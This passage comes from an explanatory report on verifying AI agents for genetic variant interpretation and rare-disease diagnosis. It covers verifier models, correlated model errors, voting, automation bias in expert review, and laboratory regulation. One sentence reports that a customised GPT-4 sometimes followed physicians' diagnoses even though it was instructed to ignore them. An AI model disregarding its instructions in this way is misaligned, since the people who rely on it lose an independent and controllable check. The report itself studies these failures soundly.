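On average, GeneAgent's final names were only slightly better than those from the same GPT-4 without verification. For the 1,000 gene sets in the largest group, the average score was 0.705, compared with 0.689 for GPT-4, where 1 means identical to the reference. The number of nearly identical names rose more clearly, from 104 to 170 across all gene sets. But GeneAgent added both the databases and the checking step to GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't show which of them helped.

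### Hygieia: redrafting until the verifier accepts

*A Versatile AI Agent for Rare Disease Diagnosis and Risk Gene Prioritization* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Hygieia, an AI agent that works with patients' symptoms, medical records and genes. To protect privacy, the current version doesn't search for information on specific variants.

In one system for diagnosing suspected rare diseases, GPT-5 gathers information and drafts a diagnosis, then Claude Sonnet 4.5 judges whether it is correct. The researchers chose a checker from a different company "to reduce model bias". If Claude rejects the diagnosis, GPT-5 drafts another until Claude accepts one or the attempts run out. Both models now have successors.

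When the attempts run out, the published algorithm has GPT-5 draft one more diagnosis and returns it unchecked, with the same "verified model output" label as an accepted diagnosis. The cases that use up every attempt are probably the hardest, so returning no diagnosis would be safer.

Each retry also gives the verifier another chance to accept a wrong diagnosis. If the verifier accepted 20% of wrong diagnoses and its errors were independent, it would have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of accepting at least one of five wrong diagnoses from GPT-5. Telling GPT-5 why Claude rejected a diagnosis could help it avoid another wrong one. The paper's text describes updating the prompt after a rejection, but the algorithm reruns GPT-5 with the same prompt and information.

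Liu and colleagues report that the verifier helped with both diagnosis and gene ranking in an ablation, which removes one component to measure its effect. They show this result only in a figure, without exact numbers. The text doesn't compare Claude with GPT-5 as the verifier, so the benefit of using a second company's model is unknown.

### CausalOdyssey: confirm, flag or refute

*CausalOdyssey* (Chen, 2026) gives much more detailed figures on a verifier. CausalOdyssey uses Gemma 4 26B, an open model that a hospital can run on its own computers, to rank rare diseases by how well they explain a patient's symptoms. Code then collects evidence about the top-ranked disease: typical symptoms that the patient lacks, symptoms the patient has that the disease doesn't usually cause, and whether the biological pathways that Gemma cited involve the disease's genes. In a separate call, Gemma reads this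 evidence and answers "confirm", "flag" or "refute". The clinician sees this verdict, but it doesn't change the ranking.

| Verdict | Share of 1,108 patients | Top-ranked disease correct |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm | 57.6% | 51.4% |
| Flag | 29.8% | 15.5% |
| Refute | 12.6% | 12.1% |

A confirmed diagnosis was about four times as likely to be correct as a refuted one, but almost half of the confirmed diagnoses were still wrong. By these figures, the verifier confirmed about 310 of 712 wrong diagnoses and flagged or refuted about 68 of 396 correct ones. It therefore caught 56% of the errors and raised false alarms on 17% of the correct diagnoses.

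Chen also tested whether fixed rules could do as well with the same evidence. Under the most natural rule, the top-ranked disease was correct in 52.7% of the cases where the rule confirmed it and 27.5% of those where the rule refuted it, a much smaller gap than with Gemma's verdicts. A statistical model that combined all the evidence with Gemma's confidence in its ranking also did worse than adjusting that confidence by the verdict (an AUC of 0.748 against 0.782). Gemma's judgement therefore added something that the code's evidence lacked, possibly general knowledge of the diseases. No one has tested whether a different model would do better as the verifier.

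CausalOdyssey also shows how an ablation can mislead. When Chen removed the verifier and reran the system on 624 patients, accuracy fell by 1.3 or 1.8 percentage points, depending on how many diseases Gemma had to rank. Removing the verifier can't have caused the drop, because the verifier runs after the ranking is final. Gemma had ranked some diseases differently in the new run. In another rerun, removing the component that writes the summary seemed to raise accuracy by 2.4 points. A developer who compares one run with a verifier and one without could easily mistake a difference of this size for a real effect.

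### DiaSentinel: a test with planted errors

In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly measured how many unsupported claims a verifier catches. Their system, DiaSentinel, built for a hospital in Taiwan, writes reports on patients' risk of type 2 diabetes. The same model, Qwen2.5-14B from 2024, writes the recommendations and checks whether passages from a clinical guideline support them.

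The researchers gave the verifier 20 supported claims and 20 unsupported ones that they constructed by hand. It caught 16 of the unsupported claims (80%) and raised no false alarms. With so few claims, the true catch rate could be from about 58% to 92%, and the false-alarm rate could be as high as 14%.

In three of the four misses, the verifier answered "uncertain", which the software counts as a pass. Counting it as a warning would have raised the catch rate to 19 out of 20, but might also have flagged some supported claims. The fourth unsupported claim passed because it shared a number with the guideline passage. Genetics papers contain many positions and percentages, so such coincidences could be common.

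People wrote the false claims in the test, so it doesn't show how well the model catches its own mistakes. A model may spot an error someone else planted more easily than one it tends to make itself.

### How many errors get through

Suppose 10% of drafts contain an error and the verifier catches 80% of those drafts. Out of 1,000 drafts, 100 contain an error, the verifier catches 80, and 20 get through. So 2% of all drafts still contain an error. In general:

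remaining errors = error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With the same verifier, an agent that makes errors in 30% of its drafts would still have errors in 6% of them. If the verifier caught only 56% of errors, as in CausalOdyssey, the agent with a 10% error rate would still have errors in 4.4% of its drafts.

This calculation assumes that the system corrects every error it catches, which is optimistic. In CausalOdyssey, code checks whether the identifiers in the written summary come from the patient's record of evidence, and Gemma has one attempt to fix any that don't. Only 24.9% of the summaries passed, and the system replaced the rest with a standard template.

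False alarms add to the cost. The next table uses the same 1,000 drafts and the same 80% catch rate.

| False-alarm rate | Correct drafts held | All drafts held | Share of held drafts with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 80 | 100% |
| 5% | 45 | 125 | 64% |
| 17% | 153 | 233 | 34% |

If a specialist needs ten minutes to dismiss each false alarm, 153 false alarms take about 25 hours. If two out of three warnings are wrong, the specialist may also start to dismiss warnings without checking them properly.

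In a system that revises drafts automatically, a false alarm can also create a new error. Suppose the laboratory study in the invented case of the woman with a family history of ovarian cancer had been real and sound. If the verifier wrongly rejected it, the agent would remove the study's points and report her variant as "uncertain significance" instead of "likely pathogenic".

A verifier that rarely flags sound claims can still flag many error-free reports. If it wrongly flags 2% of sound claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag about a third of error-free reports with 20 claims (1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%). A laboratory should therefore measure false alarms on whole reports as well as on single claims.

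### When both models make the same mistake

A verifier is least useful when it shares the first model's mistaken assumptions. For example, the first model might mistake an old-style variant name for a modern one and cite a paper about the wrong variant. A verifier that makes the same mistake will find the name in the paper and label the claim supported.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected from random choice. The overlap was larger between more accurate models, so shared errors may persist as models improve.

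The overlap also inflated some grades. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models, those less accurate than the grader scored too high, because the grader marked wrong answers correct when it had given the same ones. These models are now old, and they answered without sources. A verifier given the paper should do better, at least if it reads the paper correctly.

Shared errors limit the benefit of adding more verifiers. In the example above, 20 of the 1,000 drafts still contained an error after the first check. A second verifier that independently catches 80% of those would leave 4. But if 10 of the 20 errors come from a misconception that all the models share, the second verifier catches 8 of the other 10 and leaves 12.

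### Repeated runs and voting

Repeating a check helps only with errors that vary from run to run. DiaSentinel's verifier checked the same 40 claims three times and gave the same verdicts each time, so it missed the same four errors in every run. Chen had Gemma rank the diseases three times and took a majority vote on the top one. The vote was correct for 34.9% of patients, compared with 35.3% for a single run.

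Even unanimous answers are often wrong. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) examined medical questions for which all eight answers agreed. On three standard question sets, 13.4% to 22.3% of the unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set, written to challenge experts, 79.0% were wrong.

Voting among different models has mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested it in another field and found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer.

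*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to voting and reports that agreement between models can be a better check than a model trained specifically to grade reasoning. But every model in its panel gave the same wrong answer to 6 of 198 science questions, or 4 after the researchers excluded two doubtful cases. In those four, the models shared a convention or rule of thumb that didn't fit the question. None of the six questions was about biology, but genetics also has conventions, such as how variants are numbered.

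### One objection or a majority

How a system combines its verifiers matters as much as how many it has. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in another field in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, which covers the checking of benchmarks for AI agents. Their tool, BenchGuard, uses models to look for faults in a benchmark's instructions, reference solutions and marking. Five models from 2025 and 2026 independently searched for faults in 50 bioinformatics tasks, where experts had already identified 24.

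| Who has to report the fault | Known faults found |
|---|---|
| The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 of 24 (54.2%) |
| At least one of the five models | 20 of 24 (83.3%) |
| At least two | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| At least three (a majority) | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |

The majority vote found fewer faults than the best model alone, because it discarded faults that only one or two models had flagged. A laboratory that wants to catch errors should therefore hold a draft if even one verifier flags a fault.

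The five models also missed some of the same faults. Together they missed four of the 24, but given how many each one found, they would have missed only about one if their misses had been independent. The 83.3% detection rate depends partly on which language model was used to judge whether a reported fault matched a known one. With two other models as the judge, the rate was 79% and 71%.

Pooling the five models' reports produced many false alarms. Of the 383 reports, including duplicates, 272 didn't match a known fault. Tu and colleagues sorted through those 272 in less than an hour and found five more faults that were probably real. Running all five models cost less than $15, so a laboratory's main expense would be the specialists' time.

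### A different model or new evidence

Using a verifier from another company, as Hygieia does, is sensible but may help only a little. Kim and colleagues found that, after accounting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies in one dataset, and 7 points more often in another. Two companies may also offer the same model under different names. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

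Giving the models new evidence is more promising. *Unanimously Wrong* repeated the questions that the models had answered unanimously, adding retrieved evidence against those answers. The majority answer changed in 14.0% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong, but in only 3.3% to 5.5% of those where it had been right. Telling the models to play devil's advocate without added evidence changed none of 746 unanimous answers.

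A verifier for variants should therefore check the draft's cited sources and also search for evidence against its conclusion. It could look for experiments in which the protein worked normally, healthy people who carry the variant, or another variant that explains the family's illness. Such a search would still miss many errors, since about three-quarters or more of the unanimous wrong answers didn't change even when the models had evidence against those answers.

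## Do expert reviewers catch the remaining errors?

Errors that get past the code and the verifier reach a laboratory specialist, who decides whether to sign the report. A specialist can recognise a weak experiment or an implausible diagnosis that no rule covers. But specialists have little time, and errors can be harder to notice in a finished, well-written draft.

### Clinicians working with ClinGeX

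Zheng and colleagues tested ClinGeX with 45 clinical genomics professionals and 135 cases. Three groups of 15, each at a different centre in Shanghai or Hong Kong, did one task each:

- Variant analysis: decide which of the 28 ACMG/AMP criteria apply and how strongly, then choose the class.
- Rare disease: judge whether a set of candidate variants explains a patient's symptoms.
- Cancer: recommend the next step for a patient with a tumour and rate four proposed statements about it.

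Each participant worked on nine cases. For three, they could use the internet and their usual databases but no AI. For another three, they could also use DeepSeek's public chatbot, and for the remaining three they could use ClinGeX instead. Three different people assessed each case, one under each condition. Panels of three experts wrote the reference answers in advance and judged the free-text answers without knowing which condition they came from.

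| Task | Correct without AI | Correct with DeepSeek | Correct with ClinGeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variant analysis | 22.2% (10 of 45) | 15.6% (7 of 45) | 51.1% (23 of 45) |
| Rare disease | 28.9% (13 of 45) | 31.1% (14 of 45) | 57.8% (26 of 45) |
| Cancer | 31.1% (14 of 45) | 20.0% (9 of 45) | 64.4% (29 of 45) |

ClinGeX's advantage over both other conditions was statistically significant in all three tasks. DeepSeek and no AI differed by only three, one and five cases out of 45, and the paper's text reports no significance test for these differences. Chance could easily explain them, so they don't show that DeepSeek harmed or helped. Zheng and colleagues nevertheless present the two lower DeepSeek scores as a sign that hallucination is dangerous.

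The cancer questions may also have put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. GPT-5.5 drafted them from published case reports, and five models, including DeepSeek-V4, answered the drafts. Another model then checked that the questions were hard enough to be useful. Some of the tempting statements that participants had to rate were wrong answers from these five models.

In the variant task, the share of participants' criteria that were not in the panel's reference answer was 10.4 percentage points lower with ClinGeX than without AI, and 15.3 points lower than with DeepSeek. The paper's figure labels this share the "hallucination rate", but it doesn't count invented papers. Participants using ClinGeX also found a larger share of the panel's criteria, 28.6 points more than without AI, and were less likely to classify a variant as more harmful than the panel had.

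Even so, 22 of the 45 variant analyses done with ClinGeX did not meet the panel's standard. The standard was strict, requiring the exact class, every criterion in the reference answer, and a strength within one level of the reference for each. Sixteen of the 45 analyses had the wrong class.

The study can't show how many of the agent's errors the participants caught, because ClinGeX never worked on these cases alone. A wrong final answer could mean that the participant accepted a wrong draft, changed a correct one, or misread the draft. ClinGeX chose the right class for 89.9% of the ClinVar variants in the earlier test, but those were different cases. Comparing each draft with the participant's final answer would show how often participants corrected the agent and how often they made its answer worse.

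Participants' confidence only weakly predicted which answers were wrong. In the rare-disease and cancer tasks with ClinGeX, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.65 (0.5 is chance). A laboratory that asks for a second opinion only when the first reviewer feels unsure would therefore miss many errors.

By the participants' own estimates, ClinGeX also cut the median time for a variant analysis from 60 minutes without AI to 15, and for a rare-disease case from 30 to 15. The estimates don't separate searching from checking. Spending less time searching is a clear benefit, but some of the time saved may previously have been spent reading the papers closely.

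### A month of routine use

Zheng and colleagues then let 11 experienced specialists, who each prepare reports on more than 500 cases a year, use ClinGeX for a month on cases they chose themselves. The specialists gave feedback on 96 analyses and adopted ClinGeX's conclusion fully in 70, partly in 21 and not at all in five. The combined rate of full and partial adoption, 94.8%, shows that the specialists found the conclusions acceptable but not that the conclusions were correct. Nobody compared them with a reference answer, and accepting a wrong conclusion would also have raised the rate.

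The specialists gave feedback on most of their conversations with ClinGeX, with 96 submissions for 111 conversations, so they probably didn't leave out many failures. But they chose which cases to bring to ClinGeX, and there was no comparison group. The trial's rules also barred ClinGeX's output from influencing any report or treatment, so accepting a conclusion had no consequences for a patient.

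One case shows how an agent can help a reviewer without settling whether a variant is inherited. A laboratory had found a variant in TP53, a gene linked to inherited cancer, in 8% to 18% of the blood DNA of an older man with metastatic prostate cancer, well below the half expected of an inherited variant. ClinGeX listed other possible origins, including mutated blood cells, DNA from the tumour, and a mutation present in only some of his body's cells. It suggested testing other tissue before anyone told the family they might have an inherited risk. The specialist adopted this advice in full.

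### Unsolved cases at Boston Children's Hospital

Jaech and colleagues included expert review in their study's method from the start (*NEJM AI*, June 2026). OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes how researchers from the company, Boston Children's Hospital and Harvard reexamined 376 cases that earlier specialists had failed to solve. They used o3 Deep Research, a 2025 OpenAI model that has since been replaced.

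For each case, the model received the patient's symptoms as HPO terms, sometimes a doctor's notes, and a filtered table of variants. The table gave each variant's rarity, predicted effect, ClinVar classification and signal quality. In most cases, it covered the child and both parents. The model proposed the most plausible genetic explanation and listed the evidence for it.

At least two team members then reviewed each candidate under the ACMG/AMP criteria and settled disagreements by consensus. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only if:

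1. qualified experts had reviewed the evidence and classified the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic;
2. a laboratory certified under US federal rules had confirmed it;
3. the clinical team had given the result to the family.

| Group | Cases diagnosed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Early psychosis | 2 of 15 | 13.3% |
| Neurodevelopmental conditions | 10 of 100 | 10.0% |
| Neuromuscular disease | 4 of 61 | 6.6% |
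| Sudden unexpected death in childhood | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| All groups | 18 of 376 | 4.8% |

Doctors elsewhere had already made seven of the 18 diagnoses, but the records the team reviewed didn't include them. Those seven are good evidence that the process can find correct answers, since the other doctors had reached them independently. The other 11, or 2.9% of the cases, were new. In several cases, public databases already listed the variant as pathogenic or likely pathogenic, so a program that regularly compared old cases with ClinVar might have flagged it without a language model.

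Other diagnoses needed more than a lookup. In one case of early psychosis, the model linked a run of low-quality results on chromosome 22 to the child's heart, immune and psychiatric problems, and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing. The input table did not list this deletion, but further sequencing confirmed it.

Laboratory confirmation is very effective against that kind of error, because a new test shows whether the DNA change is there. It is much less effective when reviewers misjudge the strength of evidence. If two reviewers overrate an experiment and classify a harmless variant as likely pathogenic, a repeat test will still find the variant. Showing that a variant causes disease takes different evidence, such as experiments on the protein or more affected families. OpenAI therefore presents another of the model's ideas, that a small deletion in the gene S1PR1 contributed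 to a patient's vitiligo, as a hypothesis that needs experiments.

### What the team knew before it started

The researchers had first developed their method on solved cases. In 48 of 51 cases covering a range of rare diseases, the model found the right gene and variant in both runs. It did so in 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In a third set of 15 cases, it always named the right gene but found both disease-causing variants in only 12. The team used these cases to improve its prompts, so the model would probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

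The model also gave each answer a confidence score. The lowest score for each case averaged 85.6 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or gave no answer. The scores were not calibrated, so a score of 85 doesn't mean an 85% chance of being right. Even with averages this far apart, some wrong answers can have high scores.

The scores helped the reviewers concentrate on promising candidates, but the reviewers could also see the scores while judging the evidence. A high score may have made them more lenient toward a weak candidate, and a low score may have made them dismiss a true diagnosis too soon. Having two reviewers doesn't fully solve this problem, because the same score can influence both. A laboratory could use the scores to set the order of review but hide them from the people who judge the evidence.

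### Unmeasured false leads

The process found 18 diagnoses, but the study didn't measure false leads, reviewers' time or cost, so it doesn't show how much work they took. According to OpenAI, the study also didn't measure changes in patients' care.

ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026) reports that the model took about six to ten minutes per case, or roughly 38 to 63 hours for all 376. Catherine Brownstein, one of the lead researchers, told ABC News that "a human has to review everything that the AI does."

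If the model named one candidate in every case and two reviewers each spent half an hour on it, they would have worked roughly 376 hours in total, or about 21 hours per diagnosis. If only a third of the cases produced a candidate worth reviewing, the figure would be about seven hours per diagnosis. Either could be acceptable for families who have waited years for an answer, but a hospital can't plan a service without knowing which is closer to the truth.

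The number of diagnoses the process missed is also unknown. The 358 cases without a diagnosis may include some in which the model named the wrong gene and others in which the reviewers rejected the right one.

### Over-reliance on a fluent draft

People tend to accept a computer's answer without checking it enough, which researchers call automation bias. Language models may make it worse because their wrong answers can be as well written as their right ones. The best recent evidence comes from areas of medicine other than genomics.

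NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For one group, the researchers had put serious errors into some of ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% of the participants consulted it. Despite their training, those who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

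The same research group then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians saw only the suggestions. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with a numerical rating, which the researchers calculated by averaging the ratings of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

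The trial tested the two warnings together, so it doesn't show which of them helped. When the rating models share a mistake, the traffic light will be green beside the wrong evidence, and reviewers may check that evidence less carefully than they would have without a light.

An explanation can help reviewers if it contains something to check. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and scans. A control group worked without AI, and three other groups each received GPT-4's answers in a different format.

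| Format of GPT-4's answer | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over the control group |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, ranked | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points |

The step-by-step answers were right in one more case than the unexplained ones, which may explain part of their advantage. Spitzer and colleagues argue that the reasoning also helped radiologists find and correct errors. The ranked list looked like the lists doctors write themselves, but it made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions, according to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*.

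A radiologist can check each step of an explanation against the scan on the screen, but a genomics specialist who reads that "functional studies show a loss of activity" has to open the paper to check it. An explanation can also be wrong, as when AVA called two of the reads behind an artefact "pristine". Chin and colleagues describe AVA as an auditable second reader because a specialist can inspect its recorded reasoning, but the specialist needs to look at the reads as well.

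### Putting the evidence beside each claim

The *Evidence Aggregator* produces output designed for this kind of checking. Its developers at Microsoft worked with rare-disease analysts after first studying their needs. Microsoft Research's *Using AI to assist in rare disease diagnosis* describes that earlier study. The tool, which mainly ran on GPT-4-Turbo, takes a gene and returns a table instead of a conclusion. Each row describes one person in a published paper who carries a variant in that gene. The columns give the variant's names, the person's symptoms, the inheritance pattern and a link to the paper.

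An analyst can therefore check a single cell without reading a long summary, and the tool never proposes a class that could influence the analyst's view of the evidence. The developers also preferred to include too many papers rather than too few, because they considered a missing paper much worse than an irrelevant one. In their final test, the tool found 97% of the relevant papers, and 83% of the papers it returned were relevant.

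It was less reliable at matching variants to people. It found 95% of the variants in the papers but only 78% of the correct variant-person pairs, and it gave the right inheritance pattern 77% of the time. An analyst who uses the table to count affected relatives should first check those columns against the paper.

Eight analysts worked on unsolved cases for an hour without the *Evidence Aggregator* and, on another day, for an hour with it. The average time per case fell from 27.2 to 17.9 minutes, and the number of papers they read in the hour rose from 2.5 to 6.0. Some of the gain may come from practice, because everyone used the tool in the second session. Two of the eight analysts also co-wrote the paper.

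Just over half of the analysts rated their trust as positive. All accepted that the table would contain some errors, and most said they would check everything. One said, "I'm not taking the information in the table blindly." The developers didn't test whether the analysts noticed the wrong entries, and people who intend to check everything may not do so on a busy day.

The developers also found errors in their own reference table, which they had compiled by hand. It repeatedly disagreed with the tool's output on 470 points. Expert analysts then reviewed these points without knowing which answer came from the tool, and sided with the tool on 235 of them, or half. Two reviewers working separately agreed only 61% of the time. Disputed points are harder than average, but these results show that one expert's reading of a paper isn't a perfect check either.

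### Judging the evidence before the conclusion

A reviewer who knows the agent's conclusion may look mainly for reasons to agree with it. One possible remedy is to have the reviewer judge the evidence before seeing the conclusion. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a version of this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 physicians and a customised GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering, while the other answered first, then saw the analysis and could revise their answers.

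The physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who answered first scored 75%, then 82% after revising. The two groups' final scores did not differ significantly, but the group that saw the AI's analysis first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 percentage points.

In this trial, the AI scored 87% on its own, so agreeing with it was usually a good strategy, and the researchers hadn't planted any errors. The result therefore doesn't mean that reviewers should always see the conclusion first. The order probably matters most when the draft is wrong, which the trial wasn't designed to test. Even in this trial, the physicians who answered first lost points on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases after seeing the AI's advice.

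The physicians also influenced the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, it listed all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them and 3% when it hadn't. It sometimes followed them despite being instructed to ignore them. Everett and colleagues warn that this can compromise the AI's independence. An agent should therefore finish its draft before it receives the specialist's opinion. Otherwise, its agreement with the specialist will be only weak evidence that the conclusion is correct.

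In the invented case, the specialist could first see the laboratory study of the altered protein, with the relevant passage, the figure, and the variant's name as the paper prints it. The specialist would record whether the study concerns the woman's variant and how much it should count. The software would show only afterwards that the agent counted the study as strong evidence and called the variant likely pathogenic. If the specialist gave the study 1 point instead of 4, the total would be 4 instead of 7, and the software would hold the report until someone resolved the difference.

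This takes longer than approving a finished draft. A laboratory could reserve it for variants whose classification would change if one criterion changed, or for results that could lead to surgery or a change of drug.

### The workload from false alarms

Even a well-designed review becomes difficult if most of the items the agent flags are wrong. If *p* is the precision (the share of flagged items that are correct), the reviewer sees (1 − *p*) / *p* false items for each true one.

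| Output | Precision | False items per true item |
|---|---|---|
| *Evidence Aggregator*, papers | 0.832 | 0.2 |
| *Evidence Aggregator*, variant and person pairs | 0.767 | 0.3 |
| AIVARI, hypotheses to report | 0.351 | 1.8 |

A specialist has to review 2.8 rows for every correct one at the precision of AIVARI, the agent that Kang and colleagues built to choose reportable findings. At 20 minutes per row, each correct finding takes 57 minutes of review, including 37 spent on false ones. If every row took 80 minutes, as a single hard variant can, each correct finding would take nearly four hours. Many false rows will be quicker to dismiss, but the specialist doesn't know in advance which ones.

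Screening papers creates similar work. The *Evidence Aggregator* team screened 4,401 papers by hand to build its reference table and found 392 relevant, about one in 11. For Saadat and Fellay, gpt-4o-mini kept 90% of relevant abstracts and 41% of irrelevant ones. If it had first filtered the 4,401 papers at the same rates, the team would have had about 2,000 left to screen, roughly one in six of them relevant. This would have cut the reading by more than half but lost about 39 relevant papers. The comparison is only an illustration, because the two projects defined relevance differently.

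### Sampling what the agent cleared

If specialists review only the items the agent flags, they won't see what it missed, and the laboratory may conclude that the agent misses nothing. In AIVARI's test, 6.7% of the groups that the agent cleared contained something to report.

The remedy is to give specialists a random sample of cleared cases, preferably mixed with flagged ones so that the specialists can't tell them apart. If 6.7% of cleared groups contain a missed finding, a sample of 44 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If the rate is 1%, the same chance requires a sample of about 300. A laboratory that finds no errors in 20 cleared cases has therefore learned little about rare misses.

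The sample has to be random because the agent may assign high confidence to cases it gets wrong. Extra checks on low-confidence cases are useful but can't replace the random sample. The specialists also have to search for evidence themselves in at least some of the sampled cases. If they see only the papers the agent found, they will probably repeat its mistake when it has missed the decisive paper.

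## What must a laboratory show before it relies on such an agent?

Before a laboratory uses an agent routinely, it has to validate the agent by testing it on cases with known answers, under the laboratory's own conditions, against limits the laboratory set in advance. Sampling can find the agent's errors only once the agent is in routine use.

A laboratory needs more than a developer's published accuracy. In *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment*, a review of AI in clinical chemistry, Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad (2026) warn that a model validated in one laboratory may do worse in another, because differences in samples and measurements change the data it receives. In genomics, the low scores on Oxford Nanopore data in LatchBio VariantBench suggest that the sequencing machine alone can greatly affect performance.

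In the United States, the laboratory's director is legally responsible for the quality of its reports, including work that the director delegates. The specialist who signs a report is responsible for its interpretation. Both keep these responsibilities when the laboratory uses an agent.

### US laboratory law and accreditation

The main US law is the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA). Its regulations took effect in 1992 (Epstein Becker Green, *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations*, 2026), so they were designed for measurements, not for conclusions written by a language model. A laboratory that develops its own test must establish the test's accuracy and precision, among other things, before it reports patients' results, but the regulations don't state how to measure the accuracy of a paragraph about a variant.

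Many laboratories also seek accreditation from the College of American Pathologists (CAP), whose inspectors work from checklists. The 2025 edition has a new requirement, GEN.20315, for a process that identifies, controls and monitors risks in advance. Newitt (2026) reports in *2025 checklist* that CAP wants laboratories to start developing this process when they introduce a new method, instrument or workflow. An agent would be a new workflow, although the requirement isn't specific to AI.

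The same edition contains a disclaimer that forbids people to rework the checklist's text with AI. In Path News Network's *Essential Checklist Updates for Laboratory Accreditation* (2025), a CAP official explains that this is because the text is CAP's intellectual property. The disclaimer is easy to mistake for a rule on laboratories' use of AI.

### When the software is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and for decades it has argued with laboratories over whether tests they develop themselves count as devices. In May 2024 it issued a rule stating that they do. A federal court in Texas struck the rule down on 31 March 2025. The FDA did not appeal, according to AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025), and it restored the old wording that September. It has returned to its earlier policy of "enforcement discretion", under which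 it mostly leaves these tests to CLIA.

In *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025), the FDA estimates that the repeal brings savings of about $1.4 billion a year and lost benefits of about $3.7 billion, but the ranges overlap enough that either could be larger.

Software that advises doctors comes under separate guidance, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency last revised on 29 January. Such software is not a device if it meets four conditions:

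1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic instruments.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results, patient records and published studies.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently.

The guidance counts genetic sequences and variant files as patterns, so software that interprets them does not meet the first condition. The table shows how the FDA treats several kinds of software.

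| What the software does | Medical device? |
|---|---|
| Finds variants in sequencing data, or interprets their clinical meaning | Yes |
| Reads a patient's variant file and recommends approved treatments | Yes |
| Lists approved lung cancer drugs after a doctor enters the result of an FDA-authorised test of the gene EGFR | No, if the doctor can review the basis |
| Matches a patient's medical information to published papers | No, on the same condition |
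| Gives treatment recommendations directly to patients | Yes |

These conditions apply to a language model as they do to any other program. The fourth explicitly addresses automation bias and calls for software to disclose missing or corrupted data, which would cover an empty gnomAD result. The guidance is not binding, and software can meet the fourth condition without proof that doctors review the evidence.

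A company that sells an agent for interpreting variant files should therefore expect the FDA to treat the agent as a device. It is less clear how the FDA would treat an agent that a laboratory builds for its own test, because the guidance describes the software as a device, but the FDA mostly leaves the laboratory's tests to CLIA.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs CLIA, is now looking at the same boundary. On 16 July 2026, it and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for comments on updating the regulations. Innolitics' *CMS Is Reopening the Boundary Between AI Medical-Device Software and Clinical Laboratories* (2026) describes the question as whether a company whose software helps interpret patients' laboratory data is doing laboratory testing as well as making a device. The request does not change any requirements, and comments closed on 14 September.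 Sundling (2026), in *Urgent action needed for safe laboratory testing*, cites a pathologists' society that expects a proposal to loosen the rules.

### The European Union

The EU's In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation covers diagnostic software as well as test kits. It puts human genetic tests in its second-highest risk class. An outside body must assess commercial products in that class. After several postponements, older products in the class have until the end of 2028 to comply.

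The EU's AI Act requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems, which include AI in diagnostics that need outside assessment. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published by The National Law Review in July 2026, reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as diagnostics, and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk systems. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, including large language models, apply to the model's developer and don't cover how a laboratory should validate an agent.

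### What the professional bodies recommend

Professional societies have published little on language models in variant interpretation. Two US societies, ACMG for medical geneticists and AMP for molecular pathologists, jointly developed the variant classification criteria. An undated list of documents ACMG is preparing covers dozens of subjects but has no entry on AI. AMP's 2026 statements mention AI mainly in connection with payment.

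The American Society of Human Genetics' public fact sheet, *Artificial Intelligence and Genetic Testing* (2025), says that professionals "will always have the last word in assessing genetic data," but it doesn't explain how they should check an AI's draft.

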